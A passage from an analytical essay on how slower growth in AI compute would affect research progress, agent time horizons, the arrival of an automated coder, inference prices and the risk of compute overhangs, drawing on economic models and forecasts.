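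They then fitted two models. In the first, research depends on the total amount of research compute. The elasticity was 2.58, so compute and labour would be good substitutes. In the second, research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the size of its best model. Larger models make each of these experiments more expensive, so cheaper chips don't necessarily allow more of them. The elasticity in this case was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

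Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with recent years only, with DeepMind only and with different price data. They report that the pattern held every time, but changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the first estimate to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Between 2014 and 2024, compute got much cheaper and companies also built much larger AI models. The first model treats the whole rise in compute per employee as a response to prices, although much of it may reflect the larger AI models. The second corrects for AI model size, but its assumed ratio of one third puts training compute on both sides of the equation. This is partly why it fits the data almost perfectly, explaining 98% of the variation. The ratio also holds the number of large experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when a company runs more or fewer.

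In the second model, if research compute and training compute both stopped growing, a company could still run the same number of large experiments. Algorithms would then improve as fast as before, although extra AI researchers couldn't speed up that progress. In the first model, research would lose the benefit of growing compute, but extra labour could make up for much of the loss. An elasticity near zero therefore makes it less likely that AI could accelerate its own development on existing chips, but it doesn't by itself mean that slower chip growth would slow research.

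Later work has clarified the question more than answered it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible limits on progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human researchers, but leaves the limits from experiments and training to future research.

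### How long the delay might be

#### A model in which compute drives everything

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modelled how slower compute growth would affect AI systems' time horizons. The research organisation METR measures an AI agent's time horizon as the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled people.

In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that efficiency improves only as fast as compute for experiments allows. More R&D compute therefore lengthens a developer's horizon in two ways, by enlarging the training run and by improving the algorithms. Over time, they estimate, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every 7 months, and if compute grows only twofold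 a year, it doubles about every 14 months.

One projection is based on OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI agents would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the past trend predicts. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the trend predicts. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

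The model's main assumption is that only compute limits research. If it also includes human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI agents could reduce the slowdown further. If effective research labour tripled every year and compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, the same equations would give a slowdown of about 36%.

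They tested part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes built with the same methods. The horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute but levelled off slightly for the models trained with the most compute. If that levelling off is real, the delays are much longer, and AI becomes able to do week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

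METR has since measured time horizons growing faster than the model's seven-month doubling, even though OpenAI's compute kept growing about fourfold a year. The model's forecast dates are therefore probably too late, and compute growth alone doesn't seem to determine how fast time horizons grow. New training methods such as reinforcement learning may explain the faster growth, but they also use a lot of compute.

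#### A model with both compute and labour

The AI Futures Model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also includes human and AI labour. One of its developers used an unreleased version to see what would happen if compute for experiments and training stopped growing. The developer used the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group. The milestone is an automated coder, an AI system that can do all of an AI company's programming.

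| When compute stops growing | Automated coder arrives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | – |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | about 9 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 1 year |

The two-year difference in timing matters so much because existing chips keep working. By 2029 developers would have several times as much compute as in 2027, and they would be only about 14 months from the milestone. The loss also builds up slowly, so an earlier stop gives it more time to grow. In the model, ten times as much compute for experiments raises research effort 2.5-fold. If compute would otherwise have grown 2.5 times a year, research effort is only about 30% lower one year after the stop, but after five years it is about a sixth of what it would have been.

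The developer explains the 2027 result by saying that about half of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which would stop growing. The other half comes from better algorithms, which would improve at about half their normal speed over the following twelve years. Overall progress would therefore run at about a quarter of its normal speed.

The estimate rests on several judgements:

- Compute for experiments would otherwise grow about threefold a year, slowing to twofold by 2030.
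- A hundredfold increase in programming labour only doubles research effort, and no amount of it can raise research effort more than 15-fold. The model's developers based the response to extra compute and labour partly on interviews and surveys.
- AI doesn't speed up the design of better chips.

If AI programmers were much more useful than this, the delay would be shorter. The results come from one person's settings, so they are weaker evidence for an automated coder arriving in 2039 than for the claim that timing matters.

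The model also assumes that a developer's compute stops growing, rather than the world's. If the world total stopped growing at the start of 2027, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep quadrupling theirs for another 8 to 14 months, and chips awaiting installation would add a few more months. Their compute would then stop growing in late 2027 or 2028, between the two cases in the table. The delay would probably be several years, but less than nine.

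### Higher prices and limits on use

A chip shortage affects inference immediately, because companies need chips to serve customers every day. Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that global capacity to produce tokens was growing 3 to 4x a year, while demand was growing about 10x. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though hyperscalers planned to spend nearly $700 billion that year.

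Suppose customers would want ten times as many tokens next year at today's prices. The table shows how much the price would have to rise to bring demand down to supply.

| Growth in supply | If a 1% higher price cuts use by 1% | If a 1% higher price cuts use by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 2.9× | 1.7× |
| 2× | 5× | 2.2× |

If compute grows more slowly, developers may ration their models through usage limits, slower answers or less free access. They would first cut uses that earn little money. People could still use older abilities cheaply, because the price of a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Part of that fall comes from better chips and would slow if chips improved more slowly, but much of it comes from smaller models and better software.

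A compute shortage raised Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026. Demand exceeded the capacity the company had booked 12 to 18 months earlier, so it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose to $17 billion and that the company returned to an operating loss. The $567 million loss is weak evidence about compute costs because it includes a $2 billion charge for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made a profit.

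Inference also competes with research for chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. Moving a tenth of its R&D compute to inference would have let it provide about 25% more inference. If compute stopped growing, developers would be tempted to keep moving compute from research to inference, and research would slow down by more than the models predict. A developer might instead turn away customers to keep compute for its next AI model, but it would then have less income to pay for chips.

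### Whether a slowdown stores up compute for a later jump

Some critics argue that a slowdown would create a compute overhang, a store of unused computing power that would cause a sudden jump in AI abilities when the slowdown ends. This is a good argument against pausing training while chipmakers keep selling chips. It is much weaker against slowing chip production, because fewer unused chips would accumulate.

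The table compares several two-year restrictions. The compute stock starts at 1 and would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, and no chips retire.

| During the two years | Stock when the restriction ends | Stock one year later |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Large training runs stop, chip sales continue | 6.3 | 15.6 |
| Chip production stops, and so does all preparation for it | 1 | 2.5 |
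| Chip production stops, but designs keep improving | 1 | 4.4 |
| Chip production stops, but designs and factories keep advancing | 1 | 10.4 |

If a ban stops training but compute keeps growing, developers can start training runs more than six times as large as before on the first day after the ban ends. This jump mostly brings them back to where they would have been without the ban, but it gives them and everyone else less time to adjust than steady growth would. Developers may use part of the extra compute for inference during the ban, and can switch it to training afterwards.

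If chip production and all preparation for it halt, growth later resumes where it left off, two years late. If only chip design continues during the halt, compute catches up moderately afterward. Compute grows tenfold in a single year only if companies also keep building chip factories, memory plants and power supplies, which earn nothing during the halt. Companies might do this for a short halt with a known end date, but investors would be unlikely to pay for it during a long or indefinite one. Buyers could also save their chip budgets and spend them after the halt, but if factories can't produce more chips, the extra money would mostly raise prices.

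Unused algorithmic improvements could also accumulate if researchers developed methods that help only models too large to train during the slowdown. But most improvements help smaller models too, so developers would use them as soon as they found them.

A slowdown in chip supply may also limit growth after supply recovers. If the leading developers responded to the slowdown by taking chips from other users and cutting back on experiments to enlarge their training runs, they would have fewer chips left to reallocate later. Their compute could then grow only as fast as new chips arrived.
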